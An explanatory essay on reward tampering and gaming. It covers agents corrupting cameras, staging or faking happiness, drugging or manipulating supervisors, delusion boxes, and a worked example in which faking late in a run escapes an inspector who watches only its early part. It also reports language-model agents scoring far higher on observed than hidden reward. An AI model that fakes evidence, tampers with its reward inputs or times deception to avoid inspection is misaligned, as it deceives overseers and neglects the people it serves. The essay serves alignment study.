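# Faked Evidence of Human Welfare: How AI Agents Can Mislead a Learned Reward Model

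## What does a reward learner observe, and how can it be misled?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring the results of its actions. The score is called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. Training gradually changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

Chess and Atari games have a built-in score, but tasks such as answering email or looking after a household do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes learning a reward from user feedback, such as comparisons between two stretches of behaviour or demonstrations of the task. A separate reward model learns from this feedback to predict how much the user would like other outcomes, and the agent trains on those predictions. The proposal assumes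 that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it.

Suppose a company builds a household robot and wants it to make the residents' lives go well. Nobody can write a formula for that, so the company shows volunteers video clips of home life, asks them how well the people in each clip are doing, and trains a reward model on the answers. Once the robot is in use, the model scores camera footage from the house. The score rises with smiles, laughter and relaxed conversation, and falls with tears and slumped shoulders. The robot's policy then adapts toward whatever behavior raises the score.

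### From the state of the world to the score

The chain begins with the state of the world, which is how the residents really are, including things no camera picks up, such as an untreated illness or a debt someone is hiding. Light from part of that world reaches the cameras and becomes the observation. The reward model turns the observation into a number, and the robot receives the number as its reward. Write s for the state, O for the process that produces observations and R for the reward model. The reward is then

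r = R(O(s)).

The reward depends on the state s only through the observation O(s). If a contented household in state s and a miserable household in state s′ produce the same footage, then O(s) = O(s′) and both earn the same reward, however good the learned reward model R is. Longer recordings help only if they differ between the two households.

Much reinforcement learning theory skips the observation step and makes reward a function of the state itself. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, objected that in the real world reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that this observation can be corrupted. They gave three other reasons why a reward function departs from its designer's wishes: designers do not fully know their own preferences, they cannot express all the preferences they do know in a program,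 and the agent's actions, which they meant to affect the state, may also affect other parts of the chain.

The same report relates the gap to the good an agent does:

true value ≥ expected agent utility − misalignment.

True value is what the designer can expect to get, by the designer's own standards, and agent utility is what the agent is built to maximise, normally its total reward. Misalignment is the average absolute difference between the two standards, after rescaling to common units, over the histories that the agent's policy brings about. A high score therefore guarantees a good outcome only when misalignment is small. This guarantee is a lower bound, so a system can do better than it predicts. Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of their day did, because their reward functions were crude but the systems had too little ability to exploit them. For example, a robot rewarded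 for smiles that can only make tea and tidy up has few ways of producing a smile except by pleasing someone. Because misalignment depends on what the policy actually does, a small gap measured with that robot is weak evidence about a more capable one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples of reward hacking a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. It recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. This is sound advice for a warehouse, where someone can count the boxes, but it is harder to follow for well-being, because any separate metric, such as a questionnaire or a heart-rate monitor, is another indirect observation.

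### Corrupted, misleading and faulty observations

Everitt and Hutter drew the chain as a causal graph and asked whether the designer could have specified each link wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent's actions could alter it. They described three kinds of failure for the observation.

In observation corruption, the agent manipulates the hardware or software of its sensors. Their example is a surveillance agent that earns reward for less crime and short-circuits its cameras, so that every picture goes black and no crime appears. The extreme version is the "delusion box" from earlier work by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent surrounds itself with an apparatus that gives it complete control over its observations. The household robot could use a simpler method and feed last Christmas's footage into the video line.

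Observations can also mislead when every sensor works correctly. A vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can point its sensors at a clean part of the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an earlier version, in which an office-cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. If the household robot carries the camera on its own head, it could spend the day facing the one resident who is laughing at the television. The footage would be accurate but would give a false impression of the household because of what the robot chose to film.

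The remaining failure is a fault in the observation process, which Everitt and Hutter called observation function misspecification. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there. Similarly, if a robot's camera software repeats the last clear frame whenever the light is poor, a robot that makes someone laugh at dusk could keep receiving the score for that laugh all evening.

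All the published examples in this group were hypothetical, and Everitt and Hutter labelled them as such. They show where a failure could occur, but not how often it does.

### Failures that come with a learned reward model

A reward model that keeps learning from people has more parts, and each part can fail. Everitt and Hutter called such a model a reward predictor. In their set-up, a human watches the world through one channel and supplies training data, while the predictor computes the reward from another, the agent's own observations. The person and the predictor may therefore receive quite different information about the same evening. The table pairs their examples with counterparts in the household.

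| Part of the set-up | Example from Everitt and Hutter | Counterpart in the household |
|---|---|---|
| The person who gives feedback | An agent gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything | The robot keeps the residents slightly drunk |
| What that person sees | An agent plants stories about its own good works in the supervisor's news feed | The robot edits the clips that a relative reviews before rating it |
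| Training data, altered | A city-management system submits citizens' preferences to itself and approves its own actions | The robot presses the rating button |
| Training data, misread | A robot asks a leading question, and the predictable answer counts as a preference | The robot asks, "Isn't the house nicer now?" |
| The reward model, badly designed | A predictor has too few parameters to represent what people want | A small model scores every quiet face as unhappy |
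| The reward itself, overwritten | An agent bypasses its reward function and sets the reward to the maximum | The robot writes a perfect score into memory |

In one real case, an agent misled a human viewer by placing its hand so that it seemed to hold an object.

The example closest to the household robot is in their section on learned reward predictors, where they discuss the agent's observations. An agent learns a reward function from reading books. Its predictor infers that happiness is good but cannot tell a genuine smile from a fake one. The agent then persuades its supervisor that they would look more attractive with a smile painted on their face.

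Everitt and Hutter counted the painted smile as a misleading observation. The weak step is the predictor's inference from smile to happiness, since the camera accurately records a smile on the face. The case would therefore fit just as well in the table's row for a badly designed reward model. It also requires the agent to talk a person into something, which a robot confined to making tea could not do. The story is a hypothetical of two or three sentences, with no argument that a trained predictor would make this mistake.

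### Tampering with the input, rewriting the reward, gaming the model

The 2018 report carries a notice that a later paper by the same authors supersedes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the version with two further co-authors, drops the older classification and divides reward tampering into two problems.

An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it. For instance, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could design its own update and install a reward function that always returns the maximum. The residents' faces would then no longer affect the score.

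Input tampering leaves the reward function intact but gives it inaccurate information. A designer assumes some relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter for the task, and allows for some variation in it. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues also turned this definition into a formal model. The 2018 report had classified the GPS bug as a faulty observation function, but here it is an example of input tampering, as is the delusion box.

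Reward gaming requires neither kind of interference. The agent finds outcomes that the reward model scores too highly and produces them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a minimal example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. In this setting, a proxy can be hacked exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. The example involves no sensors. The household robot would be gaming its reward model if it told jokes all day while a resident's illness went untreated. The laughter would be real and the cameras would work, but the model would give laughter too much weight.

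Gaming and tampering need different fixes. Leike and colleagues thought a more accurate reward model could in principle solve gaming, though they said that whether it can be solved in practice may be the greatest weakness of their approach. They looked to the integrity of the software, hardware and feedback to prevent tampering. Securing the video line would not stop an agent from using jokes to game the reward model.

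### Where the boundary is unclear

An agent can mislead a reward learner without altering the camera by holding a photograph of smiling residents in front of it. The equipment works as before and the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so a definition of tampering based on that relationship would miss this case. Everitt and colleagues discussed this example, and it is why they defined input tampering by only the task-relevant features of the world. Their test is roughly whether the observation would change as it should if someone changed the relevant fact. With the photograph in place, the camera would show smiling residents even if the real ones were miserable, so the observation no longer depends on their welfare.

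The test also classifies some of the other cases. A painted smile stays in place when its wearer becomes unhappy, so it counts as input tampering even though the 2018 report recorded no altered sensor. A miserable resident would presumably laugh less at the jokes, so the link between mood and footage survives and the case remains gaming. The vacuum cleaner that stares at clean floor is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues gave a turn of the agent's head as an example of permissible variation, but a designer who allowed the robot to look around is unlikely to have intended it to look away permanently. The classification then depends on an intended range that the designer may never have written down.

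Part of the difficulty, which Everitt and Hutter noted before the test existed, is that the division between state and observation is a modelling choice. Under a strict definition, the state includes the position of every atom, so the photograph is part of the state. Everitt and Hutter mostly used a looser definition, in which anything that directly affects the information in the sensors, including the photograph, is part of the observation.

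Published papers use conflicting labels. The 2018 report describes a factory robot that puts up coloured tape so that its reward function registers the job as done, and classifies this as observation corruption. The reward-modelling paper of the same year, which Everitt co-wrote, classifies such adversarial inputs as gaming. The 2021 paper separates tampering from gaming in its introduction but later describes input tampering as a type of gaming. It is probably best to treat gaming and input tampering as partly overlapping, and to ask which link failed in each case.

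The same difficulty arises in one of the simple grid environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In these environments, the agent observes one reward while a hidden performance function records what the designers want. The agent in this one should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The paper calls this reward gaming, although the bucket changes the agent's observation.

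Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the environment with language models as agents. The prompts gave the models the grid, their identity in it and the available actions, but not the objective or the reward structure. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward against 3.41 in hidden reward, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 against 3.64. The observed scores therefore overstated the watering, which Çağatan and Zhao describe only as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gap does not establish that either model sought out the bucket to raise its score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had no gap, with 5.01 on both measures, but the best possible hidden score was about 15, so it had not watered many tomatoes either.

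## Would a happiness detector accept fake happiness?

The household robot resembles a design by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years, and he wanted those machines to care about everyone. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed controlling what the machine finds rewarding instead.

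He proposed that engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforces a behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values.

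Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His article does not consider a machine that produces the expressions of happiness without the happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), made this possibility his main objection.

### The exchange of 2003

In May 2003 Hibbard defended his plan on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. One correspondent suggested that tiny robots could invade people and keep them chemically blissful. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that drugs bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. He also explained that happiness in a person's brain is the signal that something good has happened, while the machine's brain values observing that signal.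 In the notation r = R(O(s)), the machine's reward therefore depends on the observation O(s).

Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule. On 29 May Hibbard offered a draft that would apply to any learning machine above a speed he guessed at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The rule would require human happiness to be the machine's only initial value. An algorithm would define happiness after experts on human behaviour had trained it by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that people have labelled.

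Yudkowsky replied that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy this definition, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The machine would appear to work as long as it couldn't physically replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

On 30 May, Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. That model would equate happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, which starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles and ends up loving its mother. He said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

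Hibbard's comparison with his marriage is weak, because a husband has many motives besides hearing a happy voice, while his draft rule allowed the machine only one initial value. He made a better point in the same message, that the objection works against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe. Hibbard took this as a reason to reject the objection, but it could equally mean that the problem is general and that using a better sign than a smile would not remove it.

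### Would a superintelligence make an obvious mistake?

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, and whether a superintelligence with such a network for its values would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

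Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that he had never proposed the kind of neural network the chapter described. He also argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a happiness detector more accurate than any human. Such a detector, he said, would not confuse a picture with a person, a distinction people make easily. He later objected more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

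In a message of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any two different photographs have different pixels, so a very simple program can tell them apart. Classifying them means deciding which ones count as positive examples, and the photographs themselves do not determine that. A superintelligence would certainly notice the difference between a smiley face and a person, but it might still count both as smiles. He had said in an earlier reply that the machine does not get to review its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, because the machine is that code. He also pointed out that a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to label one "not a smile" during its training.

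Hibbard replied on 15 June that people understand one another because they broadly agree about classifications, and that nearly everyone would agree a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications.

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against his own 2001 design, in which simple machines learn the detector first and engineers then fix it in place inside a more intelligent machine. The second machine's intelligence does nothing to improve the detector, so one system can plan brilliantly and still detect happiness crudely. Hibbard had a better case for calling the smiley face a poor example. Engineers who have read the objection can include smiley faces among the negative examples, and as he said, even basic networks can learn that difference. Cases that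 nobody thinks to include are harder to handle.

### Letting people correct the detector

By then Hibbard had already given up the fixed detector, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), because the world keeps changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. He proposed two sets of learning processes instead. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce it. The second would learn how to act, and its reward would be happiness as the first set recognised it. He also wanted long-term happiness to weigh heavily, and proposed counting dead people as maximally unhappy so that killing an unhappy person would never increase the reward.

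The revision helps with the missing training examples, because people can object if the detector accepts a mannequin, and the detector can then change. But the machine also has to observe agreement, which can be faked. Yudkowsky suggested tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as an easy substitute. The design is also circular, since the detector determines who counts as human and those humans judge whether the detector is right. A detector that had accepted mannequins as people could start treating their agreement as confirmation. The revision therefore works best while people can still see what the machine is doing and the machine has little influence over their answers.

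Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised a case involving real humans, in which a machine finds the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaves them switched on. Hibbard answered on 8 June 2006 that the machine should look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell replied that leaving the pleasure centres on would count as long-term satisfaction, or that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. He said he would not do this to people because he cared what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what made them happy. Hibbard answered that most people would not call someone satisfied if their pleasure centres were permanently on. People judge satisfaction by signs such as an active life, love, meaningful work and good conversation, he argued, and the machine would learn to do the same.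 He regarded what people say as one more expression of their emotions.

Hibbard kept adding evidence that the detector should consider, and his critics kept proposing ways to produce that evidence. Each addition makes a convincing fake harder to produce, because the machine has to imitate a whole way of living and not just a smiling face. But the reward still depends only on the evidence. In 2012 Hibbard himself proposed defining an agent's values in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its observations.

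### Labels that fit several concepts

The most careful statement of the objection is an essay from 2008. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, supported it with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept, in the sense he used, sorts every possible image into positive or negative. The number of possible concepts is therefore

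2^(2^65,536).

Each label rules out half of the concepts that remain. After a person has labelled n different images, 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts still fit every label. A million labels reduce that exponent, which is 19,729 digits long, by only a million. The learner's inductive bias, the built-in tendency of its learning method to prefer some patterns over others, determines which of these concepts it chooses.

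Yudkowsky illustrated this with two small datasets. In the first, three smiles are labeled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are labeled negative. The machine later receives a second, unlabeled dataset. The table shows two ways to classify the items in both datasets, with added descriptions of the concepts behind them.

| Items | Training label | "A person smiling" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
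|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Frowns, cats, boat, car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| A fourth smile | None | Positive | Positive |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Negative | Positive |
| More frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | Negative | Negative |

Both concepts match every training label. They differ only in how they classify the molecular smiley faces, which did not exist when the data was labelled. The designer prefers the first concept, but nothing in the data reflects that preference.

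The count shows only that a learner's success depends on an inductive bias close to the human one and on new cases that resemble the old. It does not show that the learner will choose badly. The same arithmetic applies to programs that recognise cats, and they do well on new photographs of cats. Ordinary new photographs usually resemble the old ones, but a machine that can create new kinds of object may produce cases that do not, particularly if it is rewarded for finding objects the detector scores highly.

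Sometimes the missing label would not exist even if someone asked for it. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was disputed. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. No one there was on life support, and the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on the labels. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus is least helpful here, because people have to argue about such a case before there is any consensus to learn.

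### The tank story

*Magical Categories* also tells a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100 they had kept back. It classified all of them correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

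Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source for the tank story and that it might not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects many versions going back to 1992, concludes that it probably never happened. Depending on the version, the network detects clouds, the angle of the shadows, or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who suggested at a conference in the 1960s that a network might be responding to brightness.

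So the story isn't evidence of how often detectors fail this way, but its logic is sound. If the test photographs come from the same two days as the training photographs, they contain the same coincidental difference in weather, so a good result on them cannot show which pattern the network learned. The same would be true of a happiness detector if its training and test clips all came from homes where nobody had a reason to fake a smile.

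### A perfect smile detector

The objection so far depends on the detector making a mistake, but Yudkowsky's essay ends with a hypothetical case in which it makes none. The machine learns a concept that covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile and make copies.

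This case is independent of the counting argument. More labels or a better learning method would not help, because every face really is smiling. The designer chose a smile because smiles usually accompany happiness, and the machine has broken that connection. The smile that Everitt and Hutter's agent paints on its supervisor's face is a milder version.

Hibbard could fairly reply that he had proposed to detect happiness, with smiles as one source of evidence among several. A detector that also used evidence from posture, voice and the person's life over months would probably reject a face wired to smile. Neither man could settle by argument whether some other arrangement would produce all those signs at once without happiness.

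### Understanding happiness and scoring it

By the 2020s, readers of the dispute had evidence that neither man had in 2008. Neural networks had learned to recognise and generate human faces in fine detail, and large language models could discuss happiness sensibly, including the difference between a forced smile and a real one. Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky had overestimated how hard it is to teach a human concept by example. *Magical Categories* does describe the central problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". It also mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero later learned chess largely from the results of games against itself, although it also searches ahead before it moves.

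Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. As they read him, he worried that it would know what people wanted but have no reason to act on it. His writing supports both readings, which concern different parts of the system.

Write w(s) for how well the residents are really doing in state s. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected score,

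E[R(O(s)) | a].

Suppose caring for the residents would earn an expected score of 8 and staging a cheerful evening would earn 9. An agent that knows w(s) perfectly would still stage the evening, because w(s) is not part of the quantity it maximises. Better understanding would help it predict which evening looks most convincing. Hibbard claimed in 2003 that an intelligent machine would see that drugs do not make people happy in the long run. This establishes less than he wanted, because the machine could see this and still give people the drugs if drugged people got the higher score.

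Progress in learned models matters more for R. Engineers could take a modern model that has a good concept of well-being and use it as the reward model from the start, which is close to what Hibbard had in mind. A staged evening would then score badly whenever the footage showed signs of staging. This improves on what seemed possible in 2008 and considerably weakens the prediction about smiley faces. But the model still cannot distinguish a staged evening from a happy one that produces the same footage. It may also fail on images designed to fool it, such as synthetic faces, even if it classifies ordinary images well.

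### How much does a face reveal?

Even without faking, a detector can only be as good as the connection between expressions and feelings. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on that connection in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that expressions of the same emotion vary substantially across cultures, across situations and between people in the same situation. They also found that similar facial movements accompany different emotions, and that a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion.

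In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols estimated how closely emotions are linked to the expressions predicted for them. Across happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, the average co-occurrence of an emotion with its complete predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. These are averages over six emotions, so they do not measure smiles in particular. The correlation also relies on people's own reports of what they felt.

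*Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) describes an experiment closer to the case of the household robot. When the researchers asked people to act frustrated, 90% of the acted cases contained no smile. When people did a task that they reported as significantly frustrating, they smiled in 90% of cases. A detector trained on the acted cases would have wrongly learned that frustrated people rarely smile. Human judges did worse than chance at recognising the frustrated smiles, but a program that tracked how each smile developed over time separated frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. On this narrow task, Hibbard was right to expect detectors that outperform people.

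There is also evidence for a more regular connection between faces and feelings. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of the 16 kinds of expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. But the study related faces to situations and did not measure what the people felt.

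For a reward model, unhappy people who smile matter more than happy people who don't, and an agent can change how common those smiles are. Suppose residents are happy half the time, and smile in 60% of their happy moments and 30% of their unhappy ones. A smile then indicates happiness with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or about 67%. If the robot gets them to smile in 90% of their unhappy moments, that probability falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. A study done before the robot arrived would then overestimate how reliably smiles indicate happiness in that household.

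### Systems that learned from facial reactions

Jaques and colleagues (2018) built a small system along these lines in *Learning via Social Awareness*. They recorded the facial expressions of a small group of people looking at sketches by Sketch RNN, a neural network that produces simple drawings. They then trained a second model to steer the network toward sketches that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In separate evaluations, people rated the new sketches more highly, and their faces were significantly more positive. The ratings provide a check other than the facial expressions used for training, but both measure how much people liked a drawing, not how well they were doing.

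*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui and colleagues, 2020) used people's facial reactions as evidence about a task. Participants watched an agent play a simple driving game imperfectly, and their pay depended on its results. A neural network learned to infer from their faces how good each event was. It could rank events from recorded reactions, improve the agent's policy from live ones, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a task it had not trained on. The researchers could check the network's inferences against the game's known score, but no such score exists for a person's well-being.

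These systems show that facial reactions carry enough information to train on. They are poor tests of Yudkowsky's objection, because a program that can only draw sketches or steer a taxi around a grid can get a smile only by doing something the viewer likes. Yudkowsky had predicted that systems this weak would behave well.

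## When does faking the evidence pay better than doing the task?

The sketching program and the taxi could get a smile only by earning it. A more capable agent could also fake the evidence, but that would not always be the better option. Faking takes preparation, it may destroy information the agent needs, and someone may notice. Honest work takes effort too. An agent that picks whatever brings the most reward will fake the evidence when doing so leaves it with more reward than honest work, after accounting for these drawbacks.

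### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent writes the program for d as part of each action, so it can replace any observation with one it prefers.

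The comparison covers four agents, all variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI weighs every computable world that fits its history and plans perfectly, which no real computer could do. The four differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Fixes the reward at its maximum and lets other information through |
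| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at a goal defined by observations | Feeds itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because its own output teaches it nothing |

For the reinforcement learner they derived a threshold. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box being there, and r̄ the reward it expects, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

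p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

With an honest reward of 0.5, the agent switches to faking the evidence once p, its probability that the box exists, passes two thirds. With an honest reward of 0.9, it switches at about 91%. Doing well at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent switches at a much lower probability, since its utility halves with every step of delay. If it can fake success in 3 steps and the real goal takes 10, any probability above 1/128 is enough.

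Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be a poor choice for the household, because an agent that values only knowledge has no reason to prefer contented residents and might learn more by upsetting them.

### Two routes to the same reward

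The delusion box hands the agent complete control for free. Everitt and colleagues built a model in which the agent has to work for that control. They added a variable Θ to the observation function:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Here Θₜ describes how the observation at time t relates to the facts that matter for the task. In the household, Θₜ would include whether a photograph hangs in front of the lens. Input tampering means moving Θ outside its intended range. An action can therefore raise the next reward in two ways.

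- Doing the task: action → S → O → reward
- Tampering: action → Θ → O → reward

Everitt and colleagues drew these routes in a causal influence diagram, where an arrow means that one thing can affect another. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A diagram with no path from action to reward through Θ would rule out a goal of tampering. Because arrows mark only possible influences, finding such a path shows only that the goal is possible, so they claim that a standard reinforcement learner *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its input.

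They illustrated this with a small grid containing rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to the goal. It sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting one special tile adds a fake diamond to a tile in the agent's view, and visiting another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in its view as it moves, until an attempt to add a fifth clears them all.

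The task is quick to do honestly, since the agent only has to step up and then move right. But the agent gets the most reward by visiting the diamond tile until fake diamonds fill its whole view and then walking to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was.

### The break-even point

Everitt and colleagues did not work out how long an agent must run before the detour pays. The following numbers are constructed to show what the answer depends on. Suppose the agent needs 2 steps to deliver the real diamond and then earns 1 per step. Covering its view with fakes takes 10 steps and then earns 4 per step. Over m steps, with m at least 10, the totals are

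honest work: m − 2
faking: 4(m − 10).

After 12 steps, honest work leads faking 10 to 8. After 13, faking leads 12 to 11, and its lead grows by 3 with every further step. So an agent that plans 12 steps ahead delivers the diamond, but the same agent planning 13 steps ahead fakes the evidence instead.

If faking takes k steps to prepare, it wins once m exceeds (4k − 2)/3.

| Steps needed to prepare the fake | Faking wins from |
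|---|---|
| 4 | m = 5 |
| 10 | m = 13 |
| 20 | m = 27 |
| 100 | m = 133 |

Making the fake harder to prepare therefore delays the point at which faking overtakes honest work, in proportion to the difficulty. Over a long enough run, faking still earns more total reward, as long as it earns more per step than honest work does. If it earned 1 per step or less, it would never catch up.

The risk of detection changes the calculation more. Suppose each step of faking carries a 10% chance that someone notices before the agent collects its reward, and that the agent earns nothing from then on. The expected total from faking can then never exceed 36, however long the run, and faking beats steady honest work only for runs of 14 to 35 steps. In a longer run, an agent can still gain by switching to faking partway. Over 100 steps, its best plan is to work honestly for 77 and spend the last 23 preparing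 and faking, which gives an expected total of about 101.9, against 98 for honest work throughout. Because the faking comes so late, an inspector who watched only the first three quarters of the run would find nothing wrong.

An agent with a long run ahead of it also gains from lowering the 10% chance of an interruption. Ring and Orseau found an extreme version of this when they allowed the environment to modify the agent's program. Once the delusion box supplies maximum reward on every step, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program so that it stops using the box. In the simplified case they analysed, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

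### Agents that need to see

When the agent and the reward function share their observations, the agent has a reason to keep them accurate, because its later actions depend on them. An agent that tapes pictures over its own lens, for example, can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues attributed this restraint to another path in the diagram, which runs from the observation through the agent's next action to the next reward. If the reward function has its own sensors, that path no longer passes through the observation the agent would falsify, so the incentive to tamper is stronger.

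In the constructed example, suppose blindness makes the faking agent wander out of the goal area so often that it averages 1.1 per step instead of 4. With the same 10 steps of preparation and no detection, faking then beats doing the task only when m is at least 91. If the reward function has a separate camera, the break-even point drops back to 13.

Fixed ceiling cameras stop the household robot from filming only the one resident who is laughing, but they also let it feed old footage into the ceiling system while it still sees the kitchen clearly through its own cameras. Separate cameras are probably still better than shared ones if the robot cannot reach the video line, and worse if it can. Sharing sensors is not a very strong restraint on faking. The restraint weakens whenever the agent has nothing left to look for, as when it stands in the goal area with four fake diamonds in view. Ring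 and Orseau's reinforcement learner avoids it entirely by overwriting the reward and leaving the rest of the observation alone.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also fail when nobody tampers with a sensor. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms by which this happens.

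*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Suppose a household's score is its true welfare plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A household that scores 10 points above average then has an expected welfare only 5 points above average, because a high score is partly luck. Choosing the household with the highest score is still sensible here, but its welfare will, on average, be lower than its score.

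*Extremal* Goodhart arises because extreme scores can come from situations unlike those where anyone checked the proxy. For example, people who laugh more may well be happier within the normal range, but someone who laughs for sixteen hours a day is probably ill.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy, but the thing it stood for doesn't change with it. Yudkowsky's wired smile is an example. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with different aims knows which proxy is in use and arranges to score well on it. A robot that pursues its score while its designer pursues welfare would be such a party.

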